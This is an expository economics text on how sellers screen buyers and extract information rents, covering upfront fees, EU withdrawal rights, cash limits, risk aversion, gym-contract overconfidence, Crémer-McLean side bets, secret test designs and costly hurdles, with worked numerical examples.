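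Paying by action can do even better in the lending example, where Bergemann and colleagues ruled it out by assumption. Suppose the seller offers full information under a choice of two contracts, one that charges 1 if the lender approves the loan and one that charges 1 if the lender refuses it. A lender who thinks the borrower will repay with probability 0.3 takes the contract that charges for approvals. This lender approves only if the report is good, and so pays 0.3 on average, which is what the information is worth to them. A lender with a belief of 0.9 takes the other contract and pays 0.1 on average. With beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns 1/4 per lender, as much as from selling subscriptions in advance, even though lenders already know their beliefs when they sign. (She would charge slightly less than 1, so that lenders strictly prefer to act on the report.) This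 works because correcting a decision is worth 1 to every lender, whatever their belief. For the consultant's clients, the value of a corrected decision depends on v, which she cannot see.

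## What stops a seller from charging such fees?

An upfront fee works on a buyer who signs before learning some of their private information, accepts the risk of a loss and cannot back out. Many buyers do not meet all three conditions.

### Buyers who can walk away

In the warehouse example, a company could lease at once for 1/2, or wait to see whether a large order arrived and then lease for 3/4. Suppose a new law lets tenants cancel for a full refund soon after they learn whether the order has arrived. The lease is worth at least 1/2 to every company if the order arrives and at most 1/2 if it doesn't. Every company can sign at 1/2 and cancel if there is no order, so nobody waits to pay 3/4. The owner then earns 8/32 per company instead of 10/32. She would earn more, 9/32, by dropping the early offer and charging 3/4 once companies know what the lease is worth.

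European consumers have a similar right when they buy online or by mail order. Under a 2011 EU directive, they can withdraw within two weeks, and the seller must refund everything they have paid. Krähmer and Strausz (2014), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, find that under certain conditions a monopolist selling to such buyers can do no better than a single posted price, the same one she would charge in a shop where customers inspect the product before paying.

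Their argument starts from a menu of options, each with an upfront fee and a later price:

1. A buyer whose value turns out to equal the later price gains nothing by buying. Any fee would leave this buyer with a loss, so they would withdraw and reclaim it. No option can therefore have a positive fee.
2. Suppose the seller keeps only the option with the lowest later price that covers her cost, and charges no fee for it. Buyers who had picked a higher later price could have picked this option instead, so they were already gaining at least as much as it gives them. Their rent does not rise.
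3. These buyers now buy more often, and each extra purchase is worth more than it costs. Surplus rises and rent does not, so the seller earns at least as much as before. She also stops losing money on any buyers whose later price was below her cost.

Without the right to withdraw, the first step fails, so a menu of options with different fees can pay.

The argument covers menus in which a buyer either gets the product or does not. To rule out lotteries as well, Krähmer and Strausz need the ratio (1 − Gᵢ(x))/gⱼ(x) to fall as x rises, for every pair of types i and j. Here Gᵢ(x) is the chance that a buyer of type i has a value below x, and gⱼ(x) is the density of type j's values at x. This condition holds, for example, if high values are at least as common as low ones within each type.

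### Who gains from a right to withdraw

A seller with this kind of market power never gains from the right, because it only restricts what she can offer. Buyers may gain or lose. The table compares the warehouse with two versions of an example from Krähmer and Strausz, in which the product costs 1/4 to supply and half of the buyers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other half are keener, and the chance that one of them has a value below x is x² in one version and x¹⁰ in the other.

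| Market | Seller earns without the right | Buyers keep without the right | Seller earns with the right | Buyers keep with the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse leases | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| Keen buyers, x² | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.186 | 0.084 |
| Keen buyers, x¹⁰ | 0.349 | 0.025 | 0.301 | 0.078 |

In the warehouse market, nobody gains. Companies with v above 3/4 lose their early lease at 1/2, and the rest are no better off than before. In the second market, the seller loses more than buyers gain. In the third market, buyers gain slightly more than the seller loses, because the single price is lower than the later price less keen buyers would otherwise have faced.

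Krähmer and Strausz point out that these comparisons leave out dishonest sellers. A shop that must take goods back has less reason to exaggerate when describing them, although an honest shop might offer refunds voluntarily to show that its goods are sound. Under perfect competition, sellers would offer the right to return goods without being required to.

### When early screening still pays

Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2020), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a single price to be best for the seller when buyers can refuse any purchase that would leave them with a loss once they know their value. When these conditions fail, the seller does better by offering a menu that buyers choose from before they know their value. With two types of buyer, the less keen type then gets the product only some of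 the time. Their leading example is online display advertising, where publishers often charge no upfront fee.

An example with this pattern has a product that costs nothing to supply. Two thirds of buyers are keen and will value it at $6 or $10, with equal probability. The rest will value it at $4 three times in four and at $10 otherwise. The best single price is $6, which earns $4.50 per buyer. Suppose the seller instead asks buyers to choose one of two plans before they know their value:

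- Plan A lets the buyer purchase at $6.
- Plan B lets the buyer purchase at $7, or take a one-in-three chance to purchase at $3.

Nobody can lose money under either plan, so a right to withdraw makes no difference. Keen buyers expect to gain $2 from either plan, and less keen buyers expect to gain $1. If each type settles the tie by choosing the plan the seller prefers them to take, keen buyers take plan A and the others take plan B. The seller then earns about $4.83 per buyer.

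Less keen buyers accept the higher price of $7 because they will usually want the cheap lottery, while keen buyers expect to pay the full price more often. Riley and Zeckhauser showed that lotteries don't help when buyers already know their values, but here buyers have to pick a plan before they know them. The example violates Krähmer and Strausz's condition because the less keen buyers' values are bunched at $4, with none just above it.

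Heumann (2020), in *Supplement to "Information design and sequential screening with ex post participation constraint"*, gives another example, in which a buyer learns in two stages and the seller earns more than with the best single price. But *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing* (2019) shows that, under its assumptions, a single price earns at least half as much as the best early-screening menu.

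The proof treats each early type as a separate market. A seller who could see the types and price each market separately would earn at least as much as one who has to screen them, and a single price earns at least half of what those separate prices would earn.

### Buyers who are short of cash

A buyer who cannot pay a large fee at signing limits the seller in much the same way as a buyer who can reclaim the fee. In the earlier example, lenders who did not yet know their beliefs would each pay 1/4 for a subscription that included every report. If they have less than 1/4 in cash at signing but can pay for reports later from the proceeds of their lending, the seller charges a smaller fee plus a price per report.

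| Cash at signing | Fee | Price per report | Seller earns | Lenders keep | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

With 0.10 in cash, lenders still keep no rent, but the price per report stops some of them from buying. They keep a rent only when they have less than 1/16 in cash, which is the average rent they would keep if there were no fee. Krähmer and Strausz find the same pattern when the law lets a seller keep part of a buyer's payment. If that part is small, the seller keeps it from every buyer's payment and charges a single price on top.

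Such limits also exist outside shops. California forbids employers to demand cash bonds from job applicants, and a contractor whose costs overrun can go bankrupt instead of finishing at a loss. *Dynamic Screening with Liquidity Constraints* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) studies a purchaser who needs one job done in each of two periods. Each job is worth 1 to the purchaser, and the supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 each time. If the supplier can bear losses and signs before knowing any costs, the purchaser can charge the supplier the whole expected surplus of 1. If the supplier already knows the first cost, the purchaser earns 0.75.

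If the supplier cannot bear a loss in either period, the purchaser gets about 0.57 in the model, not much more than the 0.50 from posting a separate price in each period. The purchaser pays only the reported cost of the first job and rewards a low report with better terms on the second. The supplier never needs cash in advance, but keeps about 0.24.

### Selling information to buyers with budgets

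Chen, Xu and Zheng (2019), in *Selling Information Through Consulting*, study information buyers with limited budgets. In their example, one of two keys opens a box, and the seller knows which. The buyer can try only one key. Half of the buyers value the contents at $120 and have $50 to spend. The others value them at $80 and have $100 to spend. Since a guess succeeds half of the time, the information is worth $60 to the first group and $40 to the second.

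The best single price is $40, which earns $40 per buyer. Chen and colleagues improve on it with two offers. A buyer can pay $50, or pay $100 and get $61 back. Buyers with only $50 cannot make the larger payment, so they take the first offer, and the others take the second and pay $39 overall. The seller earns $44.50 on average. The deposit works because a buyer can pretend to have less money than they do, but not more. (It would fail if the first group could borrow $50 for an afternoon.)

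The buyers with $50 keep a gain of $10, but this is not an information rent, because even a seller who could see their type could not collect it. Chen and colleagues prove that when budgets are private and the buyer's type reveals nothing about the seller's information, the seller can always earn the most possible with a deposit and a partial refund. When the seller knows the budget, one payment is enough.

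### Buyers who dislike risk

Suppose a software licence costs nothing to supply and will turn out to be worth $100 or $60, with equal probability. A buyer who does not mind risk will pay up to $80 for it in advance. A buyer who has $100, and whose satisfaction is the square root of their final wealth including the value of the licence, will pay only up to $79. At that price they end up with $121 or $81, and the square roots of these average 10, the square root of the $100 they started with. This buyer is no better off than without the licence, so the $1 discount is compensation for risk and not a rent.

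The discount grows with the risk. If the licence is worth either $100 or nothing, the same buyer will pay only $43.75 in advance. The seller then earns more by waiting and charging $100 to the buyers who turn out to want it, which brings in $50 per buyer on average.

*How to sell an app* (2014) considers the extreme case of a buyer who buys only if there is no chance of a loss. If a licence could be worth $100 or $60, this buyer will pay at most $60 in advance. The seller cannot do better by waiting until buyers know their values, since the best price is still $60 then. The buyer gains $20 on average, the same as with a right to withdraw.

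Risk aversion can also help a seller whose buyers already know their values. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (2017) shows that she can offer lotteries alongside a certain purchase and charge more for the certain purchase, because buyers who dislike risk are less tempted by the lotteries. If they are averse enough to risk, she can take nearly all of their value.

### Buyers who already know

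If lenders have formed their beliefs before the seller arrives, a subscription earns no more than the 1/8 per lender that the seller would get from selling the report itself. When buyers already know their value, a fee they pay is just part of the price.

Buyers may also learn their private information before they sign. Suppose a lender can learn their belief early at a cost of 0.04. If the subscription costs 0.25, looking first is worthwhile, because avoiding a bad purchase is worth 0.0625 on average. The seller can prevent this by cutting the fee to 0.20, where looking first brings the lender no net gain. Each lender then keeps 0.05 on average, although none of them has private information when they sign.

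In most markets some customers know their needs and others do not. *Informing Consumers about their own Preferences* (Inderst and Peitz, 2012) models a telephone or electricity company with both kinds of customer. The table applies this model to the earlier numbers. Light users value each unit at $3 and heavy users at $4, a customer is equally likely to be either, and q units cost q²/2 dollars to supply.

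| Share of customers who know their type | Units for light users who knew | Units for light users who did not | Rent of heavy users who knew | Average rent of customers who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | – | $0 |
| 2/5 | 1 | 2.67 | $1.83 | $0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | $2.00 | $0.75 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

As more customers know their type, the company has more to gain from selling a decent plan to light users. Uncertain customers could buy that plan too, and would gain from it if they turned out to be heavy users. The company therefore has to leave them a rent, even though they haven't learned their type. Inderst and Peitz conclude that rules requiring companies to tell customers about their past usage can help even the customers who ignore the information.

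### Buyers who misjudge themselves

A fee can take at most the whole rent, because a buyer would refuse to pay more. This assumes that buyers predict their own behaviour correctly. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England, using records of each visit over three years. Members could pay a flat monthly fee, pay for a year at once, or pay by the visit.

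The main comparison covers 866 members who first chose the monthly contract and received no employer subsidy. Over their first six months they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 per visit. A ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit, and 80 percent of them would have saved money with passes. Among monthly members who joined early enough to be followed for long, the average loss over the whole membership was $614, out of $1,423 paid.

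DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked 48 gym users in a California shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. Someone who expects 9.5 visits would expect to spend $95 on passes, so an $80 fee seems to save $15. With 4.17 visits, the passes would have cost about $42, so the member loses about $38 a month. The contract satisfies the participation constraint at the expected number of visits, but the member ends up worse off than with the outside option.

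DellaVigna and Malmendier consider other reasons members may choose a flat fee. Members may like a predictable bill, dislike paying each time, enjoy belonging to a club, or want a membership to push them into going. The paper argues that the sums are too small for risk aversion to matter much, and that passes took only a few minutes to buy. Wanting a push to go could explain why members accepted a high price per visit, but not why monthly members waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before cancelling, at a cost of $187.

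Overconfidence explains these facts together better than a taste for flat fees does. The survey is weaker evidence because it was small and its respondents were not the people in the records. It also suggests that some people do prefer flat fees. When asked to imagine going five times a month, 18 of the 48 still preferred a $70 monthly fee to five $10 passes. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

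The monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time, but such a right protects only buyers who use it promptly.

### Three questions to ask about a fee

A reader can judge how much rent a fee is likely to take by asking three questions:

1. When does the buyer sign? If it is after they have learned their value, the fee is just part of the price.
2. What do they already know at that point? The seller has to leave a rent for anything that makes one buyer's prospects better than another's.
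3. Can they walk away later? If they can, through a legal right or because they run out of money, the seller can keep no more than they are able to lose.

A festival that sells non-refundable tickets before it announces the acts can charge close to what the average fan expects the ticket to be worth. A software company that offers a free trial cannot do this, because its customers already know what the program is worth to them when they buy. An online shoe shop in the EU sells to people who have not tried the shoes on, but buyers can return them, so the shop may do no better than one on the high street.

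## Can the seller test what buyers say instead of paying them to be honest?

The seller leaves an information rent because she cannot check what buyers say about themselves. If she can later see something related to their type, she can bet with them on it, at odds that let an honest buyer expect to break even and make a liar expect to lose. An upfront fee takes no rent from buyers who already know their type when they sign, but a bet can sometimes take all of it.

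### A bet that only a liar expects to lose

Suppose half of the shops value a product at 2 and the other half value it at 1, and it costs nothing to supply. A price of 1 sells to every shop and leaves each high-value shop a rent of 1. A price of 2 sells only to the high-value shops. Either way, the seller earns 1 per shop on average.

The government later publishes sales figures for each town. Shops that are doing well tend to be in towns that are doing well, so the figures show growth (signal A) with probability 3/4 for a high-type shop and 1/4 for a low-type shop. The seller offers the high type a fixed price of 2 and the low type a contract that costs 2.5 if A appears and 0.5 if it does not. The expected cost of this contract is:

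- for the low type, ¼ × 2.5 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1
- for the high type, ¾ × 2.5 + ¼ × 0.5 = 2

The low type pays what the product is worth to them, and the high type gains nothing by posing as the low type. The seller earns 1.5 per shop, which is the whole surplus.

The low type's contract combines a fixed price of 1 with a side bet, in which the shop pays 1.5 if A appears and receives 0.5 if it does not. A low-type shop breaks even on the bet on average, while a high-type shop would lose 1, which is exactly what it would otherwise gain by lying about its type.

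Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions in two articles, the second being *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988). In an auction, the other bidders' reports can replace the public signal. A bidder who values an oil field highly has reason to think others do too, so the seller can bet with each bidder on what the others will say.

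### When the seller can find such a bet

With many types, the seller needs a separate bet for each. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, set out the standard construction:

1. For each type, find a bet that is fair by that type's beliefs and loses money by every other type's beliefs.
2. Raise the stakes until every other type expects to lose at least as much on the bet as they could gain by posing as this type.
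3. Offer the product at this type's full value, together with the bet.

The first step is possible if and only if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs, a condition called convex independence. For example, suppose three types expect A with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and value the product at 2, 1 and 2. The middle type's belief is the average of the other two. If the middle type expects to pay 1 under a contract, the other two types' expected payments under it also average 1. At least one of them therefore expects to pay 1 or less for a product it values at 2, and can gain 1 or more by taking the contract.

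Convex independence holds for almost any beliefs when the signal has at least as many outcomes as there are types. The seller can also add an entry fee made up of bets to an existing sale without changing the sale itself. *Elicitability* (2025) explains that the fee removes the rent if its expected cost to each type equals that type's gain from the sale.

Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the argument in 1992 to infinitely many types, where the seller can take almost all of the rent. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives a counterexample in which she cannot take exactly all of it, even with an infinite menu.

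These results suggest that private information is often worth nothing to the person who has it, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. McAfee and Reny wrote that such results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm".

### Why weak signals need enormous bets

The closer the two types' beliefs about the signal are, the larger the payments must be. If the high type expects A with probability 0.51 and the low type with probability 0.49, the low type's contract has to charge 26.5 after A and pay the buyer 23.5 otherwise, for a product that type values at 1.

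| Chance of A for the high and low types | Low type pays after A | Low type pays otherwise | Seller earns with bets | Seller earns if no shop may lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 4 | −1 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 26.5 | −23.5 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | no such contract | no such contract | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column applies if a shop can refuse any deal that turns out to cost more than the product is worth to it. The seller then does best to wait for the signal and charge 2 after A and 1 otherwise. The signal still raises her profit, but a weaker signal raises it by less. With unlimited bets, her profit is 1.5 with any informative signal, however weak, and 1 with a useless one.

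*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) reports that this jump disappears when buyers dislike risk or have limited liability, meaning a limit on how much they can lose. For example, if no shop can pay more than 2.5 and the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the seller's bets cut the high type's rent only from 1 to 0.94.

Buyers' dislike of risk can make such bets unprofitable for the seller even when the buyers can afford to lose. Suppose the amounts are in hundreds of dollars, so the low type gets a product worth $100 and either pays $2,650 or receives $2,350. A buyer who has $10,000, and whose satisfaction is the square root of their final wealth, would need a discount of about $157 to accept, which is more than the product is worth to them.

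Bidders in an auction can also collude. Their payments depend on one another's reports, so when the stakes are high they have a lot to gain by agreeing on what to say.

Large bets also require the seller to know buyers' beliefs almost exactly. If a low-type shop thinks the chance of A is 0.50 instead of 0.49, the contract costs it 1.5 on average, and it refuses. If it thinks the chance is 0.48, the contract costs it 0.5 on average, and it gains 0.5. When the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, a one-percentage-point error changes the average cost by only 0.02.

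Lopomo and colleagues study a seller who knows only a range for each type's beliefs. Suppose a low-type shop's estimate of the chance of A lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and a high-type shop's lies between 0.65 and 0.85. The seller can offer the low type a contract that costs about 3.17 after A and pays out 0.17 otherwise. No low-type shop expects to lose by accepting it, and no high-type shop would gain by taking it. But a low-type shop whose estimate is 0.25 expects to gain 1/3. Lopomo and colleagues still count this as full extraction, because each type gains nothing under at least one belief it might hold.

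Bets fail when the two types' ranges of beliefs overlap. If both types might hold a belief of 1/2, any contract that a low-type shop with this belief would accept gives a high-type shop with the same belief a gain of at least 1. Lopomo and colleagues show that if the ranges overlap enough, the seller can offer only one contract. Under some further conditions, her best choice is a fixed price equal to the lowest value.

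### Buyers whose beliefs do not reveal their values

A side bet makes buyers reveal what they believe, but this is enough only if the seller can infer each buyer's value from their belief. Neeman points out that the full-extraction results depend on this assumption, which may fail even when values are highly correlated.

For instance, some shops in growing towns may be doing badly. Such a shop expects A with probability 3/4, as the high type does, but values the product at only 1. Because their beliefs are the same, any contract this shop would accept has the same expected cost for the high type. The seller can use bets to separate shops that expect growth from those that do not, but among those that expect growth, she must again choose between a price of 1 and a price of 2.

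In Neeman's example, two people are deciding whether to pay for something they will share, such as a street lamp. Each values it at 1 or 0, with equal probability. If their values are independent and the lamp costs between 2/3 and 1, no voluntary scheme can guarantee it whenever at least one of them wants it, because each would be tempted to claim a value of 0 and let the other pay.

If each buyer instead thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other has the same value, the seller can solve the problem with bets. A buyer who claims a value of 0 has to accept a bet that pays them 1 if the other also claims 0 and costs them 2 if the other claims 1. A buyer whose value is 0 breaks even on average, but a buyer whose value is 1 loses 1 on average. The seller can make the stakes as large as necessary to deter lying.

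Neeman then adds people who do not want the lamp but expect their neighbour to want it. When both people expect the other to want the lamp, neither one's belief reveals whether they want it themselves, and each is again tempted to leave the payment to the other. In a version with many people, the chance that they provide the shared good falls towards zero as the group grows.

Economists disagree about how common such cases are. Heifetz and Neeman's *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (2006) argues that full extraction is not typical once models allow beliefs and values to vary separately. Lopomo and colleagues report that later authors reached the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "typical".

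### Prices that depend on the answer

A seller of information can use that information as the signal instead of waiting for a public one. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme (2012), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information*, let the seller set a price that depends on what she reveals. Like Chen and colleagues, they use the example of a locked box, two keys and a single try. Half of the buyers value the contents at 3 and think key 1 is right with probability 0.6. The others value them at 5 and think key 0 is right with probability 0.6. Knowing the right key is therefore worth 1.2 to the first group and 2 to the second.

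The seller offers everyone the same contract, in which the buyer pays 3.6 if the answer is key 0 and receives 0.4 if it is key 1. On average, this costs the first group 0.4 × 3.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the second group 0.6 × 3.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 2. These amounts equal what the answer is worth to each group. The seller earns 1.6 per buyer, while a single fixed price would earn at most 1.2. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a single contract of this kind extracts the full surplus whenever the buyer types' beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that no type's beliefs are a weighted sum of the others', even if the weights can be negative.

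The contract has the same weaknesses as other side bets. If one group thinks key 0 is right with probability 0.50002 and the other with probability 0.49998, the equations require a payment of about 12,500 in one direction or the other. The figures printed in the article are twice as large. Buyers might also learn the answer and leave without paying, so Babaioff and colleagues suggest taking a large deposit and returning it at the end. The deposit scheme of Chen and colleagues keeps such payments within buyers' budgets.

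The model in *The Design and Price of Information* does not allow such prices. This restriction lowers the seller's revenue even in the example of the pessimistic and optimistic lenders, who value full information at 0.2 and 0.3. A seller who charged 0.36 for a report that the borrower will repay and 0.16 for a report of default would, on average, collect from each type exactly its full value. With equal numbers of each type, she would earn 0.25 per lender, compared with 0.23 from the best menu with fixed prices. But an optimist told that the borrower will repay would owe 0.36 for confirmation of a decision they had already made, and might not pay.

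The restriction fits a data seller who never learns how the loan turned out and could not collect more money after the lender reads the report.

### Checking reports against a secret

The seller can also create her own way to check what buyers say. In *Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design With Information Disclosure*, a discussion paper published as a journal article in 2020, Krähmer (2018) studies a seller who controls what buyers learn about a product. In one example, a car dealer offers test drives and secretly varies the tyres. Drivers cannot tell how much of the ride comes from the car and how much from the tyres. The dealer asks them what they felt and compares their answers with the tyres she fitted.

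Suppose a product is worth 2 or 1 to a buyer, who does not know which. The seller picks one of three settings at random and keeps her choice secret. The buyer then sees a colour that depends on both the setting and the value:

| | Setting X | Setting Y | Setting Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is worth 2 | red | green | blue |
| Product is worth 1 | green | blue | red |

The seller asks for the colour, works out the value and charges that amount. If the buyer sees red, either the value is 2 and the setting is X, or the value is 1 and the setting is Z. A buyer who says "green" instead gains 1 under setting X, where green means a value of 1. Under setting Z nobody can see green, so the seller knows the buyer lied and fines them. If both values are equally likely, a fine of 1 reduces the expected gain from this lie to zero. Saying "blue" is worse, because the buyer either gets caught or pays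 2 for something worth 1.

Honest buyers never pay the fine or lose money, so unlike a side bet, this scheme works even if buyers can walk away after seeing the colour. The seller must still be able to collect the fine from liars.

The scheme also works on buyers who know something about their value beforehand. A buyer who is 90 percent sure that the product is worth 2 expects to get caught saying "green" only one time in ten, so the fine has to be at least 9. A large enough fine leaves these buyers no rent, although a seller using upfront fees might have to leave them some.

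This holds as long as the seller's information fully determines what the product is worth, so that buyers' early knowledge affects only how likely they think each value is. Krähmer gives the contrasting example of a house, whose value to a buyer may also depend on how many friends the buyer has nearby. The seller then has to learn about the friends too. She can do this with bets on the features of the house, which the scheme has revealed, provided that buyers with different numbers of friends expect different features.

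The exact requirement is the same as convex independence, which Krähmer calls the spanning condition. If it fails, then for some values, some type must keep a rent. The warehouse example violates it because every company had the same expectations about the large order, whatever its value v. So companies would keep a rent from v even if the owner used secret settings.

Krähmer finds one way around this that works when what a buyer learns can depend on their true type as well as the type they report. For example, a product may have many features, and each buyer may care about only one. The seller asks each buyer which feature they care about and gives information only about the feature they name. A buyer who names the wrong feature learns nothing useful and cannot tell which reports would be safe.

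With a single buyer, the seller could falsely accuse an honest buyer to collect the fine. Krähmer proposes fining both sides when their reports conflict and giving the money to a third party. With several buyers, the seller does not need to know the setting. For example, she can pick a salesman at random to describe the product to everyone, where some salesmen exaggerate more than others. A buyer who hears an exaggerated description expects that the others did too, so understating it risks contradicting them.

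Ivanov (2023), in *Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design*, shows that the seller can get honest reports using a test with two settings and no fines. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test shows the buyer either their value or 1 minus their value, with equal probability. Only the seller knows which. A buyer who sees 0.3 could have a value of 0.3 or 0.7. If they report 0.2, they pay 0.2 for something worth 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 for something worth 0.7 in the second. The gain and loss cancel out on average, and buyers who dislike risk are strictly worse off for lying. Ivanov extends the idea to buyers whose attitude to risk is private, a case most models of full extraction leave out.

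Ivanov also describes a company that surveys employees about its head of human resources, who collects the answers and passes them on. If this manager does not know whether the survey asks for a score of effectiveness or ineffectiveness, inflating the numbers could backfire.

Tang, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, consider a seller who has a secret prediction of the buyer's value, perhaps from an AI model. The prediction is either exactly right or a random draw from all buyers' values. The seller doesn't know which it is, but the buyer does, because they know how much personal data they have shared.

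If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller can seal the prediction in an envelope and offer the product at that price before the buyer sees it. A buyer who knows that the prediction is right expects to pay their value and accepts. A buyer who knows that it is random expects to pay 1/2 on average and accepts only if their value is at least 1/2. The seller earns the buyer's full value when the prediction is right and 1/4 on average when it is random, which is the most she could earn without a prediction. The scheme would fail if buyers could withdraw after seeing the price, because a random prediction makes some of them pay more than the product is worth to them.

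Other distributions of values can force a trade-off. For any distribution, Tang and colleagues' mechanism guarantees the seller about 82 percent of the best possible revenue in each case. Randomizing between charging the predicted value and charging the usual monopoly price guarantees only 50 percent in each.

### Lies that work in one direction only

Sometimes buyers can misrepresent themselves in only one direction. For example, a job applicant who has to take a test cannot overstate their skill, but they can do badly on purpose. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, study how this changes the seller's problem. Their agent is a supplier who can overstate costs but not understate them, and the same reasoning applies to buyers.

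In the example with quality, type 4 keeps a rent because they can pose as type 3. If the seller can ask for proof of being type 3, as a cinema asks for a student card, she can sell types 3 and 4 their efficient qualities at full value, $9 and $16. But evidence that only type 4 can produce does not change her best menu, because it only prevents type 3 from posing as type 4, which type 3 did not want to do anyway.

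This can change when buyers' alternatives differ. When type 4 could gain $6 elsewhere, type 3 earned a rent because they could pose as type 4. If they cannot, the seller can offer quality 3 at $9 and quality 4 at $10. Her average profit rises from $2.50 to $3.25, and neither type keeps a rent. In a general model of this kind, Krähmer and Strausz prove that preventing lies in one direction always helps the seller.

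Such a ban also lets the seller give keener buyers a worse product than less keen ones, which the usual incentive constraints rule out. She rarely gains from doing so. Suppose buyers can understate their type but not overstate it, and the seller gives type 3 quality 2 and type 4 only quality 1. A buyer of type 5 can pose as type 3 and gain at least (5 − 3) × 2 = $4, the same rent as if type 4 had also received quality 2. Lowering type 4's quality therefore saves the seller nothing on type 5, and giving a keener type less can raise her profit only if it is also efficient.

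### Hurdles that cost buyers effort

A seller who cannot check what buyers say may still be able to make lying unpleasant. The economist Joseph Stiglitz imagined an insurance company that moves to the fifth floor of a building without a lift, so that only people with strong hearts apply. Yang (2025), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, asks when a seller who can also set prices gains from such hurdles, which take effort but produce nothing.

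In his example, half of the customers are low-risk, value insurance at 2 and cost the company nothing. The other half are high-risk, value it at 3 and cost the company 2.5. Selling to everyone at 2 earns the company 0.75 per customer. If climbing the stairs is effortless for low-risk customers but costs high-risk customers 1, the company can charge 2 and require the climb. High-risk customers then gain nothing from buying. If they stay away, the company earns 1 per customer overall.

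Waiting in line has the opposite effect if high-risk customers are more likely to be out of work and so have more time. Yang gives a menu that uses waiting to separate the two types, but it earns only 0.625. He proves that no menu with a hurdle can beat one without if people who value the product more also tend to find the hurdle easier. His argument has three steps:

1. Take any menu with hurdles, remove them and raise each buyer's price by what the hurdle cost them. Buyers who choose the same items as before are as well off, and the seller gains.
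2. Keener buyers found the hurdles easier, so the higher prices make the items meant for less keen buyers no more attractive to them than before.
3. Less keen buyers may now want to pose as keener ones. But if the seller ignores these lies and looks for her best menu without hurdles, that menu turns out to prevent them anyway.

The third step also requires that if a larger amount of the product creates more surplus with one type of buyer, it does so with every keener type.

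A hurdle that is harder for keener buyers can raise the seller's revenue, but the difference in difficulty may have to be large. Suppose a product is worth 2 to half of the buyers (the high type) and 1 to the rest (the low type), and the seller offers a discount to anyone who collects coupons. If the time this takes is worth 0.2 to the low type and 0.8 to the high type, she can charge the low type 0.8 with coupons and the high type 1.6 without. She earns 1.2 per buyer on average, instead of 1 without the discount. In this example, any increase in the value of the low type's time lowers both prices by that amount, so coupons raise revenue only if the time is worth more than twice as much to the high type as to the low type.

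Yang applies his result to employers who require degrees. If more able workers find both the job and the degree easier, an employer with enough market power to set wages does not gain by requiring a degree that teaches nothing useful. Employers who compete for workers may still require one, as in Michael Spence's model, where education signals ability.
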